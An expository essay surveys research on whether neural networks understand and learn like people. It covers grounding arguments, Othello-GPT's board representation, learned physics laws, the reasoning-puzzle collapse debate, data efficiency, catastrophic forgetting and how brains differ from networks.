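In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a system that learns only from the form of language (the words themselves) has no way to learn what the words mean, and they predict that it will fail as a result. In their thought experiment, two people on separate islands exchange messages through an underwater cable, which a very clever octopus taps. Though it has never seen the islands, the octopus learns to predict how each person replies. One day it cuts the cable and answers in place of one of them. Small talk goes well until the other person reports an angry bear and asks how to make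 a weapon out of sticks. The octopus has never seen a bear or a stick, so it cannot work out what to suggest.

Stevan Harnad made a related argument in 1990, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. He compared a system of pure symbols to someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every definition leads to more symbols, so at some point words have to connect to perception or action.

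The main reply is that text contains a lot of information about the world that produced it. Two islanders' small talk may not include anything about weapons, but an LLM's training text includes survival manuals, physics textbooks and stories about bears. Predicting such varied text may be easier with an internal model of what it describes. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, which gave useless replies, but today's chatbots give sensible advice. Many of them also learn from images and from the results of their actions, so the strict form of the argument no longer applies to them.

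One might still doubt that an LLM's word "bear" refers to bears. The philosopher Hilary Putnam pointed out in the 1970s that a person who can't tell an elm from a beech can still talk about elms, because the word's meaning depends partly on other people who can. An LLM's words might get their meaning in a similar way from the people who wrote its training text. A sceptic can answer that Putnam's speaker has at least seen trees. As with the Chinese room, we can't use either answer to predict what the system will be unable to do.

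### A network that learned a board it never saw

To test whether predicting text leads to a model of the world, researchers can use a world small enough to describe completely. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) uses the board game Othello. Players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc has to trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs all over the board, which keep changing during the game.

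Li and colleagues trained a small transformer, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. It received only lists of squares, with no rules and no picture of the board, and had to predict the next move. Its top prediction broke the rules 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. To test for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy after removing every game that began with a particular one of the four opening moves. Its top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time.

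They then looked for a representation of the board inside the network using probes, small classifiers that learn to predict a fact from a network's internal activity. The probes predicted whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe was wrong about 1.7% of the time. A similar probe on an untrained network was wrong about 26% of the time, so the low error rate was not due to the probe alone.

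A probe can find information that a network never uses, so Li and colleagues also tested whether the network used its internal board. They adjusted the internal activity until the probe's output showed that one disc had changed colour, then let the network finish its prediction. The predictions followed the altered position, with an average of 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 if they had not changed. This worked even for positions that no legal game could reach, with 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. The results are strong evidence that the network had not only memorised sequences of moves.

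Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg found in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) that the network's representation was simpler than it had seemed. The network encodes whether each disc belongs to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than whether it is black or white. A probe for this distinction needed only weighted sums and was right up to 99.6% of the time. Adding a single list of numbers to the network's activity was enough to change a disc's owner in the network's representation.

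They also found that in the second half of the game, the network often identified the legal moves before the layer where the full board appeared, so the board did not explain all of its predictions. Late in the game, most of the remaining squares tend to be legal, so a cruder rule may work. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) therefore treats Othello-GPT as a mixture of a world model and brittle rules of thumb.

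The AI researcher Andrew Ng cited the Othello results as evidence that LLMs build world models and so have some understanding. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) accepts that the network uses its representation of the board to make predictions, but argues that this doesn't show that it can build a new one when the subject changes. Othello-GPT also learned from 20 million complete games of Othello, whereas an LLM's training text describes a far larger world and covers most of it thinly.

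### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked for more than a usable representation. Their example comes from astronomy. Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, which allowed him to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law that also applied to many other problems:

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

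Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict planets' positions in 10 million simulated solar systems. Its predictions were almost perfect, even for solar systems it had not seen.

They then gave the model extra training to predict forces, and used a program to search for the formula that best matched the model's predictions. If the model had learned Newton's law from the orbits, a small amount of new data should have been enough. Instead, five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas, none correct. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which doesn't contain the distance. A simple method given the true masses, positions and velocities led to Newton's law every time.

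That comparison was slightly unfair to the transformer, which lacked information that the other method had. The force on a planet depends partly on the planet's own mass, and a small planet's orbit reveals almost nothing about that mass. Vafa and colleagues partly compensated by giving the transformer two true force values from every test system. They also repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, and again found a nonsensical law.

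Vafa and colleagues' tests on Othello complicate the earlier results. When they trained a network to report the whole board, it often got some discs wrong but still reported a board with the right legal moves. When they gave networks small new tasks based on the board, the networks tended to treat different boards alike if the legal moves were the same. They conclude that the networks had learned enough of the board for their original task and not much more. The original training still helped. A transformer already trained to predict moves correctly identified which colour had more discs 96% of the time, against 75% for one that started from scratch.

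*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure with gravity to the way Vafa's model received coordinates. Each coordinate was one of 7,000 separate tokens, and at the start of training, the tokens for two neighbouring positions had no more in common than any other pair. The model never learned an accurate map of space, so it could not calculate distances. Liu and colleagues gave their transformers ordinary numbers instead, and added noise during training so that small errors would not grow. These transformers learned to fit ellipses, as Kepler had.

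To get from Kepler to Newton, they also limited how far back the transformer could look. Over a short time step Δt, a planet's next position is approximately

next position = 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

A network given the whole orbit can fit an ellipse and continue the curve. A network given only the last two positions has to work out the acceleration, which depends on the gravitational force. Liu and colleagues report that the short window led the transformer to represent forces internally. They already knew the law of gravity and chose the window to suit it, so the result does not show that a network would discover an unknown law. It does show that the original failure came from the set-up rather than from a general inability of transformers.

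Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on three LLMs from 2025: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each model received a planet's positions at 450 moments and the force at ten of them, and had to supply the force at the other 440. Most results were poor, although all three models could state Newton's law if asked. The prompt did not say that the numbers were forces, so the models had to recognise that the law applied, which is often the hard part of using it.

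### "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple argued in *The Illusion of Thinking* that even models trained to reason step by step break down on harder versions of simple puzzles. They used puzzles because they could vary the difficulty without changing the rules and check every move with a program. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. In Checker Jumping, two rows of coloured pieces swap places. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the player rearranges stacks of blocks.

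"The Illusion of Thinking" tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's models on puzzles with and without extended reasoning, as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. On the easiest puzzles, the models without extended reasoning did as well or better. Reasoning helped at medium difficulty, but on harder puzzles accuracy fell to almost zero for every model. In the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks, which take 127 and 255 moves. In River Crossing, they mostly failed with three pairs, although the solution takes only 11 moves. Near the point of collapse, the models wrote less reasoning, even though they were well below their length limit. Giving them the solution method for the Tower of Hanoi or Checker Jumping barely helped.

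Critics objected that the test confused reasoning with writing out long lists. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) notes that a Hanoi solution roughly doubles in length with each disk, although each move is easy to decide. It reports that several models did very well with 15 disks when they could write a short program that prints the solution. A small, constant error rate would also produce something that looks like a collapse:

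| Disks | Moves | Chance of no error at 99% accuracy per move | At 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

Shojaee and colleagues replied in a revised version that the models failed well before they ran out of space. With eight disks, for example, the first error usually came around move 40. That answers the objection about space, but not the one about small errors adding up. Their better evidence against the second objection is that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made its first error before move 50 with 12 disks but got through more than 100 moves with 10. If every move carried the same risk of error, the first error would come at about the same point in both puzzles. An accumulation of small errors also cannot explain failure on an 11-move puzzle.

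River Crossing had a more basic flaw, because some of the original puzzles, with six or more pairs and a boat for three, have no solution. Shojaee and colleagues removed these cases and pointed out that accuracy still collapsed at three pairs. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) found that reasoning models could solve puzzles with more than 100 pairs when every puzzle had a solution. Both results can be true because a large puzzle can be easier than a small one with a smaller boat. If the boat holds four, two pairs can cross and one pair can bring the boat back, again and again. The same study found that models still had trouble with the Tower of Hanoi at around eight disks.

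The two sides also disagreed about whether writing a program for the Tower of Hanoi is evidence of reasoning. Shojaee and colleagues argued that the program is probably in the training data, so writing it reveals little. They cited the Chinese room to show that a system can use tools well without comprehension. The point about training data is reasonable, but the Chinese room doesn't help them, because Searle's room never fails and their evidence consists of failures. They also did not test people, many of whom would make a mistake somewhere in 255 moves without a physical puzzle.

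Later experiments separated some of these explanations. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) had models make one Hanoi move at a time and showed them the result, so they no longer had to keep track of the disks. Their performance still collapsed, which suggests that poor record-keeping was not the only problem. In *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model's output for seven disks looked like a solution but wasn't one. The model made 22 correct moves, then an illegal one, then another 40, and ended with the claim that every disk had reached the last peg.

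In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), by contrast, an LLM-based system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes more than a million moves. Each call to the LLM chose one move using a strategy the researchers supplied, and the system took votes among repeated calls. This is evidence that LLMs can apply the strategy reliably in small steps, but not that they could organise the work themselves.

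Newer models can handle harder puzzles, but they still have limits. *REPOT* (2026) tested GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on similar puzzles and let them write programs. The models solved nearly all the small versions of the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping, but had more trouble with Blocks World and with medium-sized versions of other puzzles. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) also reports limits on such puzzles. The models of 2025 did collapse, but that result depended too much on the answer format to support the general conclusion that reasoning models only appear to think.

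### Telling understanding from imitation

A better test would change a rule but keep the puzzle looking familiar. Suppose the Tower of Hanoi forbids moves directly between the first and last pegs, so that every disk has to stop on the middle one. Three disks now take 26 moves instead of seven. A model that had memorised the usual solution would break the new rule on its first move, while one that understood the puzzle could work out a new solution. The opposite test would change only the names of the pegs and disks. The solution would stay the same, so a system that understands the puzzle should do just as well as before.

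Learning speed is also evidence, because a network that has learned how a subject works should need only a few examples to answer a new kind of question about it. Vafa and colleagues tested this with forces. Another test is to alter a network's internal activity, as Li and colleagues did with Othello. None of these tests is decisive alone. A network might fail on forces because of how it received the coordinates, or use a correct model for some questions and a shortcut for others.

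As neural networks get better at new tasks, it becomes less plausible that they only memorise solutions, because a system cannot have memorised the solution to a game it has never seen. GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC Prize's unfamiliar games are hard to explain by memorisation. It is harder to rule out that a network relies on a large collection of shortcuts. If those shortcuts worked for every new task, the network would be as capable as one that understands, and the difference would not matter for predicting what it can do.

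The two hypotheses predict different patterns of failure. If a network has learned how a subject works, its remaining errors should look like slips, which become more common in long tasks and rarer when the network checks its work. If it relies on shortcuts, its errors should cluster on cases where familiar rules combine in unusual ways, and checking should help less because the check may use the same shortcut. Claude Opus 5's trouble with an unusual combination of rules in Guanghan Ning's puzzle games fits the second pattern. Two systems with the same average score could therefore deserve very different levels of trust on unusual problems.

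## Do neural networks learn as people do, and does it matter?

Neural networks learn very differently from people. An LLM is trained on thousands of times more words than a child hears, and its weights normally stop changing after training, whereas people keep learning all their lives. A network can match or beat people where training data is plentiful or a good simulator exists. The differences matter more when examples are scarce or the task keeps changing, which is why several prominent researchers who favour neural networks expect LLMs to fall short of human-level intelligence.

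### Comparing the data

Griffiths and colleagues estimate that people learn language from about 10 million to 100 million words. Meta trained its 2023 model, LLaMA, on 1.4 trillion tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is about 1.05 trillion words, or 10,500 to 105,000 times the human estimate. Meta trained Llama 3, released a year later, on about ten times as much text as LLaMA.

The ratio exaggerates the gap in one respect, because LLaMA also learned programming, law and several languages from that text, and no child learns all of those. It also leaves out everything a child takes in besides words, so LeCun counts bytes of visual input instead. He originally multiplied the number of hours a four-year-old has been awake by the capacity of the optic nerves. He later lowered his estimate of what each nerve fibre carries and updated the figure for LLMs.

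| | Original estimate | Later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hours awake by age four | 16,000 | 16,000 |
| Optic nerve fibres, both eyes | 2 million | 2 million |
| Bytes per fibre per second | 10 | 1 |
| Child's visual input in bytes | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ |
| LLM's training text in bytes | 2 × 10¹³ | About 10¹⁴ |
| Child's input compared with the LLM's | About 58 times | About the same |

The lower rate is more realistic. In 2006 Kristin Koch and colleagues extrapolated from recordings of guinea pig retinas and estimated that a human eye sends about 10 million bits, or a little over a million bytes, per second. Even at that rate, the four-year-old has received roughly as much raw data as the LLM.

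The number of bytes is a poor measure of how much there is to learn, though. One second of a child's view of a kitchen is almost identical to the next, while a page of text may contain dozens of separate facts. LeCun answers that a learner needs this redundancy to discover how the world is organised. People born blind are a harder problem for his comparison, because they receive none of this visual input and still grow up with ordinary language and reasoning. Touch and hearing must be enough, and LeCun's calculation doesn't count them.

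### What networks learn from child-sized data

The BabyLM challenge, which began in 2023, tests the gap by limiting how much text a network may learn from. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Gul, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets limits of 10 million and 100 million words for the challenge's two main contests. One of the main tests is BLiMP, which contains 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The dogs near the gate bark" and "The dogs near the gate barks". A network gets a pair right if it gives the grammatical sentence the higher probability.

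*A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026) reports best scores on English grammar of 81% for networks that learned from 10 million words and 86% for those that learned from 100 million. Individual people score nearly 90%, and a group pooling its answers scores 96%. So networks can learn much of English grammar from as many words as a child hears, and they learn most of it from the first 10 million.

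Small neural networks do much worse on the constructions that linguists argue about most. To turn "The boy who is smiling can swim" into a question, English speakers move "can" to the front, because it belongs to the main clause. Someone who moved the first auxiliary verb instead would say "Is the boy who smiling can swim?" Noam Chomsky argued that children hear too few sentences like this to rule out the simpler rule, so they must be born with constraints on what a grammar can be. Bazin and colleagues found that small networks barely beat chance on such questions, and that training them on 50 million words instead of 10 million didn't help. They conclude that LLMs have not refuted Chomsky's argument, although the networks' failure doesn't prove him right either.

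The word limits are also more generous than they look. BabyLM's organisers let networks read the same text up to ten times, so a network limited to 100 million words of text may process a billion. Some entrants get help from larger models. *Qwenfant* (2026), which led the 2026 multilingual contest when it was submitted, learned from text that an LLM had summarised and translated. That LLM had been trained on far more data than Qwenfant's small corpus.

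It is also unclear whether the networks learn from the same features of speech that children do. A version of GPT-2 trained on 4.3 million words of conversation with children got the same BLiMP score as one trained on the same amount of Wikipedia. Bazin and colleagues take this as a sign that networks and children learn differently, but they also cite a study in which child-oriented text did help.

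Progress has slowed in the 100-million-word contest, where no 2025 entry beat the previous year's winner (Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*). For the 10-million-word contest, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, list ten leading entries as of 8 September 2026, including two of their own. These entries scored between 36% and 41% on a test of everyday physical knowledge, where guessing would give 37.5%. They scored only 17% to 29% at tracking where an object is after someone moves it, although a toddler who has watched someone put a key in a box can usually find it.

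Children learn such things by looking and acting, so a fairer test would give the network more than text. Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tried this in 2024 with recordings from a camera on one child's head. The family filmed for about two hours a week while the child was between 6 and 30 months old, according to *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?* (2025). Vong's team used 61 hours of video with transcribed speech. One part of their network turned each video frame into a list of numbers, and another did the same for each utterance. Training made the two lists more similar when the frame and the utterance came from the same moment, and less similar when they didn't. If people often say "ball" while a ball is in view, the list for the word gradually comes to resemble the lists for pictures of balls.

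In the test, the network received a word and had to choose the matching picture out of four. It was right about 62% of the time for 22 kinds of things from the child's own videos, compared with 25% for guessing. For 64 kinds of objects in unfamiliar pictures, it was right only about 35% of the time. Vong and Lake repeated the experiment in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning* (2025), using about 500 hours of video from three children and training separate networks for each child. All the networks learned to match words to things. Their results depended more on which child's recordings they were trained on than on the design of the network.

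These networks had 61 hours of experience, roughly 1% of the time a child has been awake by age two, so their modest scores don't show that they learn less efficiently than children do. But the task was also much easier than learning a language. The original network averaged the words in each sentence, so it ignored their order and could not have learned grammar. Built-in assumptions seem to help. The network in *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026), which picks out objects and follows them from frame to frame before linking them to words, scored 2.6 percentage points higher than Vong's.

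Adding pictures has not yet helped networks in BabyLM itself. The 2025 contest for text and images received one entry, which did worse than the organisers' models on both language and vision. Charpentier and colleagues suspect that the ready-made image data they supplied was partly to blame. These experiments don't support LeCun's view that sight explains much of how efficiently children learn, though he may still be right.

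### Why new learning erases old learning

Neural networks also have trouble learning tasks one after another, because training on a new task can wipe out what they learned from an earlier one. This is called catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen even in a single unit with two inputs and output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. Suppose that in task A both inputs are 1 and the output should be 2. In task B the inputs are 1 and 0 and the output should be 3.

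| Training | w₁ | w₂ | Output on A (should be 2) | Output on B (should be 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| A, then B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 3 |
| A and B mixed | 3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |

During training on B, the second input is always 0, so w₂ has no effect on the error and stays at 1. Gradient descent raises w₁ to 3, which solves B but makes the unit get A wrong. Weights that solve both tasks exist, but training reaches them only if it keeps including examples of A. Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen found the same problem in a larger network in 1989. After learning to add 1 to other numbers, the network learned to add 2 and lost most of its ability to add 1.

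People forget too, but learning to add 2 doesn't make a child forget how to add 1. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed complementary learning systems theory, in which the brain avoids the problem by having two learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain, stores individual experiences quickly. The neocortex, the brain's outer layer, changes slowly and learns what many experiences have in common. According to the theory, the hippocampus replays recent experiences during rest and sleep, and the neocortex absorbs them a little at a time alongside older ones.

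In their example, a network that had learned about ordinary birds then had to learn that a penguin is a bird that swims and can't fly. When it was trained on the penguin alone, it quickly got the penguin right but became less accurate about other animals. When the penguin was mixed in with familiar animals, the network learned more slowly but stayed accurate about the others. The theory also fits the finding that people with damage to the hippocampus often keep old memories but can't form new ones.

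Developers of LLMs mostly avoid the problem by training on a huge mixture of text at once and then freezing the weights. When they update a model, they can mix in the kinds of data it learned from before. They can't yet reliably let a model learn from each day's work, as an employee does. Jessy Lin and colleagues measured the difficulty in 2025 by teaching an LLM new facts and then testing it on unrelated general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% when training could change all the weights, but by only 11% when they gave the model a large bank of memory slots and changed only the slots most specific to the new facts.

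The type of training also affects how much a model forgets. Idan Shenfeld and colleagues found in 2025 that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than training on example answers, even when the model ends up equally good at the new task. They argue that this is because reinforcement learning strengthens answers the model already sometimes gives, so it changes the model less.

A network can also forget skills in ways that engineers might miss if they test it only on old questions. In small experiments, Yang and colleagues found that after further training, a network could get familiar items right again but still fail to apply the same operation to new ones. As of 2026, continual learning works in restricted settings, such as adding a batch of facts, but nobody has shown an LLM that updates its own weights for months across many kinds of work without losing earlier skills.

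### Is the fault in the networks or in how they learn?

Sublime (2024), in *The AI Race*, argues that neural networks are a poor basis for general intelligence, partly because their inputs and outputs are fixed, so changing either means training again from scratch. This is too strong. In 2022, Google DeepMind built Flamingo by connecting an image network to a finished language model and training only the new connecting parts, which let the language model process images. A fixed output can also be very flexible, since a model that writes text can write commands for almost any software.

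Sublime also objects that gradient descent needs a smooth measure of error, which many real tasks lack. Reinforcement learning can still use a pass-or-fail score for each attempt, because training only has to change the probability of the attempt, and that probability varies smoothly with the weights.

His most general argument is that self-training has diminishing returns. He assumes that as a network of fixed design gets more training examples, its ability to go beyond them shrinks towards zero, so repeated rounds of self-training must level off. That is a reasonable objection to unlimited self-improvement, but it gives no reason to think that the levelling off happens below human ability. His own example, AlphaGo Zero, taught itself the board game Go and levelled off well above human ability. His definition of AGI is also more demanding than most, because it requires a system to far surpass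 the most gifted people.

His complaint about the amount of data these systems need is stronger, and LeCun, Sutton and Sutskever share it. But they think a different kind of neural network, or a different way of training one, could solve the problem.

LeCun wants networks to learn world models from video and other sensory data. A network that predicts every pixel of the next frame of a windy street has to predict the position of each leaf, which is impossible and mostly useless. In his joint-embedding design, one network turns what has been visible so far into a list of numbers, another does the same for what comes next, and a predictor estimates the second list from the first. The lists can leave out the leaves and keep an approaching car. The training method has to prevent both networks from producing the same list for every input, which would make the predictions perfect but worthless.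 One way is to make the second network a slowly updated copy of the first.

With such a model, a system could predict the results of several actions and choose the best before acting. Transformer reports that a robot running Meta's V-JEPA 2 moved unfamiliar objects on command. The model needed only about 62 hours of robot recordings to learn how actions change a scene, but it had first learned from more than a million hours of internet video. That is over 60 times as long as the four-year-old in LeCun's example has been awake. LeCun's design may learn more useful things from video than a model that predicts pixels, but it hasn't yet been shown to learn as efficiently as a child. He has since founded AMI Labs to develop the approach.

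In a 2025 essay, Richard Sutton and David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, argue that AI should learn mainly from its own experience rather than from people, by acting, observing what happens and adjusting to get more reward. An LLM in pretraining learns to predict what a person would say next, but it has no goal, so it gets no feedback on whether saying it would have achieved anything. Sutton's ideal system would keep adjusting its weights for as long as it runs, so training and use would no longer be separate phases.

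Sutton's own research shows that ordinary networks aren't ready for this. In 2024 Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues gave networks a long series of tasks, each requiring them to tell two kinds of photograph apart. Accuracy on new tasks fell from 89% early in the series to 77% by the 2,000th, about the same as for a network with no hidden layers. The networks were losing the ability to learn new tasks, not just forgetting old ones. Resetting a few little-used units at regular intervals largely fixed the problem. The remedy fits Sutton's programme well, though sorting photographs is very different from learning to live in the world.

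Ilya Sutskever thinks the central problem is that models generalise much worse than people do. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and memorises every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and does nearly as well. He expects the second to have the better career, and thinks today's models are like the first. This would explain why a model can excel at tests and still make odd mistakes in ordinary work.

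Sutskever's remedy is the hardest to assess because he hasn't published it. He has suggested that people learn efficiently partly because they can tell early whether they are doing well, and he thinks emotions may supply that sense. A chess player who loses a queen can learn from the mistake before the game ends. Reinforcement learning already has an equivalent, called a value function, which estimates future reward at each step. Sutskever's company, Safe Superintelligence, aims to build a system that learns new jobs quickly rather than one that knows every job in advance.

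### Did evolution do the pretraining?

A common reply to all these critics is that a child doesn't start from nothing. Evolution shaped the human brain over hundreds of millions of years, so it may be unfair to compare a child with a network that begins with random weights. On this view, pretraining does for an LLM what evolution and childhood together do for a person.

Anthony Zador argues in *A critique of pure learning* (2019) that animals learn quickly because they are born with brains wired for it. But a genome is too small to specify that wiring one connection at a time. The human brain has roughly 100 billion neurons and 100 trillion connections. Identifying one neuron among 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so listing every connection would take about 3.7 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has six billion bits, about 600,000 times too few even if every gene were devoted to the brain. It must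 instead contain general rules for growing a brain, such as which types of cell connect to which.

The genome's limited capacity also makes evolution different from pretraining. LLaMA's largest version has 65 billion weights, which at 16 bits each take up about a trillion bits, or 170 times as much as the genome. Pretraining can store facts about chemistry and the grammar of French in those weights. Evolution could pass on only a compact plan, so it is more like choosing a network's design and learning rule than training its weights.

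A compact plan can still make a large difference. Griffiths and colleagues note that babies seem ready from the start to track objects and look for causes, and they describe how engineers can give a network similar biases through meta-learning. A network trained on many small tasks in which things of the same kind share a shape will start to group new things by shape after a few examples, as young children do. So evolution explains some of the gap, and because its plan has to be small, engineers may also be able to find an equivalent.

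Sutskever doubts that evolution fully explains why people can learn from little data. He accepts that people may inherit much that helps with sight and movement, but argues that reading, mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared anyone for them. People learn these skills from little data too, which suggests to him that they have a better general way of learning than neural networks do. One reply is that new skills may reuse old abilities, as reading reuses vision and speech.

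### Can context and notes replace learning?

Defenders of LLMs can also argue that the slow part of learning is over before anyone uses the model. In-context learning is fast, and it can't cause catastrophic forgetting because it doesn't change the weights. In 2024 Google gave Gemini 1.5 Pro a grammar book, a word list and about 400 example sentences in Kalamang, a language with fewer than 200 speakers. The model then translated into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same materials. Seth Aycock and colleagues later found that such models learn mostly from the example sentences and little from the grammar explanations, but a few hundred sentences is still very little data.

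Charpentier and colleagues cite evidence that the parts of a transformer responsible for in-context learning appear only after 2.5 billion to 5 billion tokens of training. At three-quarters of a word per token, that is 19 to 38 times as many words as in BabyLM's larger contest. A child learns new words from a few examples long before hearing that much language. In-context learning can therefore make a finished LLM an efficient learner, but it doesn't explain how to build such a learner from a child's experience.

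What an LLM learns from its input also lasts only as long as the input does. Developers extend it with external memory, such as notes or a database that the model can search. GPT-6 Astra scored nearly perfectly on ARC Prize's games with fuller memory, which is good evidence that this can be enough for a task that lasts hours. Over months, the notes pile up, and the model has to find the right one and realise that it applies. Skills are also often harder to write down than facts. Someone who has never practised the violin can't play it just by reading a teacher's notes, and an LLM with frozen weights can only read its notes. How much this limits the model depends on how many skills it already has from training.

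### When inefficient learning is enough

A system that learns slowly can still surpass one that learns fast. AlphaGo Zero played about 200 million games against itself. Sublime calculates that a person would need nearly 45,000 years to play that many games at two hours each. AlphaGo Zero nevertheless became better than any human player and discovered moves that surprised professionals.

Engineers can partly make up for networks' inefficiency by copying what one network has learned. Transformer's reporter needed 50 hours of supervised practice to qualify for a driving test in Florida, which comes to 1,500 miles at 30 miles an hour. Waymo's self-driving system has covered more than 200 million miles on the road and billions more in simulation. But each new Waymo car starts with everything the system has learned, without the practice that every new teenager needs.

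This works for Go because a computer can play unlimited games cheaply, and for driving because a company can afford a fleet of cars and a simulator. It wouldn't work for a disease with only 40 known patients, or for a new employee learning how one small firm operates, because more computing power wouldn't provide more real examples. A network could still do well by drawing on what it has learned about other diseases and firms, but it would need to generalise from a few examples, an ability Sutskever thinks today's models lack.

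## How alike are neural networks and brains, and do abler networks resemble brains more?

Neural networks and brains have very different parts and probably learn in different ways. Yet when a network learns to recognise objects or predict text, its internal activity often predicts some of the activity in a brain given the same images or words. For several years, networks that were better at their tasks also predicted brain activity better. This no longer holds for the most accurate vision networks, and in language models the improvement levels off at sizes that developers now consider small.

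### Living neurons and artificial units

Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That’s OK* (2025) notes that McCulloch and Pitts's neuron of 1943 was "all-or-none". Living neurons also send signals of this kind, called spikes, which are electrical pulses that last about a millisecond and are roughly the same size every time. But a neuron can fire many times a second, and the timing of its spikes can matter as well as their number. The output of a modern artificial unit is usually interpreted as a firing rate, so 0.8 might mean 80 spikes a second, and the timing is lost. Some abilities depend on timing, such as locating sounds, which people do partly from differences of as little as ten microseconds in when a sound reaches each ear.

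An artificial unit adds up all its inputs in one step, whereas a living neuron receives its inputs on dendrites, branches that can process signals before passing them on. According to *Dendrites and Efficiency*, Poirazi and Mel showed in 2003 that predicting the output of a pyramidal neuron, a common type of cell in the cortex, took a network with at least two layers. One layer was for the dendrites and one for the cell body.

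Some human dendrites can compute exclusive or, a function that no single-layer perceptron can represent. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* describes a dendrite that produces an electrical pulse when either of two input pathways is active, but not when both are. This works because the dendrite's response is largest for an input just above the threshold and shrinks as the input gets stronger. An artificial unit could do the same with an unusual f. If both weights are 1 and f switches on only when the total is between 0.5 and 1.5, the unit switches on when exactly one input is active.

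In 2021 David Beniaguev, Idan Segev and Michael London measured how complicated a neuron is by training networks to imitate one. They fed random spikes to a detailed simulation of a pyramidal neuron from a rat's cortex and trained networks to predict, to the nearest millisecond, when it would fire. Good predictions required a network of five to eight layers. When they removed the NMDA receptors, which help dendrites respond nonlinearly, from the simulation, one hidden layer was enough.

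Experiments that train a network to imitate a neuron measure how hard the neuron is to copy, not how many artificial units could do its job in a brain. They therefore don't show that one neuron does the work of a deep network. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree* reports that the seven-layer imitation network had 9.2 million parameters, but that four layers did nearly as well. The same paper describes a second imitation network with 31 million parameters, which was larger mostly because it used time steps of 0.2 milliseconds instead of 1. The size therefore depends on how finely the network has to reproduce the neuron's timing. Estimates of the brain's total computation depend on whether they count the units needed to copy each neuron or the units needed to do its job.

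Brains and networks are also wired differently. In the visual cortex, areas that send signals to a higher area usually receive signals back, whereas most image-recognition networks pass signals only forwards. The feedback seems to help with difficult images. In 2019 Kohitij Kar and colleagues studied objects that monkeys could recognise but the networks of the time could not. The information needed to identify these objects appeared in the monkeys' visual cortex about 30 milliseconds later than usual, which leaves time for signals to travel back and forth. A transformer also passes signals one way through its layers, although each token it produces then becomes part of its input.

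Brains also use dopamine, serotonin and other neuromodulators to alter how strongly whole groups of neurons respond and how readily their connections change. In a cluster of about 30 neurons that controls a crab's stomach, different chemicals make the same circuit produce different rhythms. LLMs have no close equivalent, though changing their instructions can greatly alter their behaviour without changing their weights.

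These differences don't prove that artificial networks are less capable, because many simple units can replace one complicated neuron, just as a few extra units let a network compute what one perceptron can't. But they do make counting units or connections a misleading way to compare a network's size with a brain's.

### Could a brain use backpropagation?

Backpropagation works out how to change each weight from information that a living connection probably doesn't have. Consider a chain in which an input x passes through one hidden unit to one output, with no nonlinear function, so that the output is w₂ × w₁ × x. To reduce the error, backpropagation changes w₁ by an amount proportional to

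(target − output) × w₂ × x

The value of x is available where the input meets the hidden unit. But w₂ is the strength of a later connection, and signals travel along a nerve fibre in only one direction. A brain would need a second set of connections running backwards, with strengths that always matched the forward ones. Researchers call this the weight transport problem.

The backward signals raise other difficulties. They have to carry both positive and negative errors without disturbing the activity that carries information forwards. Each connection also has to store a record of its earlier input until the error arrives. Finally, backpropagation relies on smooth functions, while a neuron either fires or doesn't.

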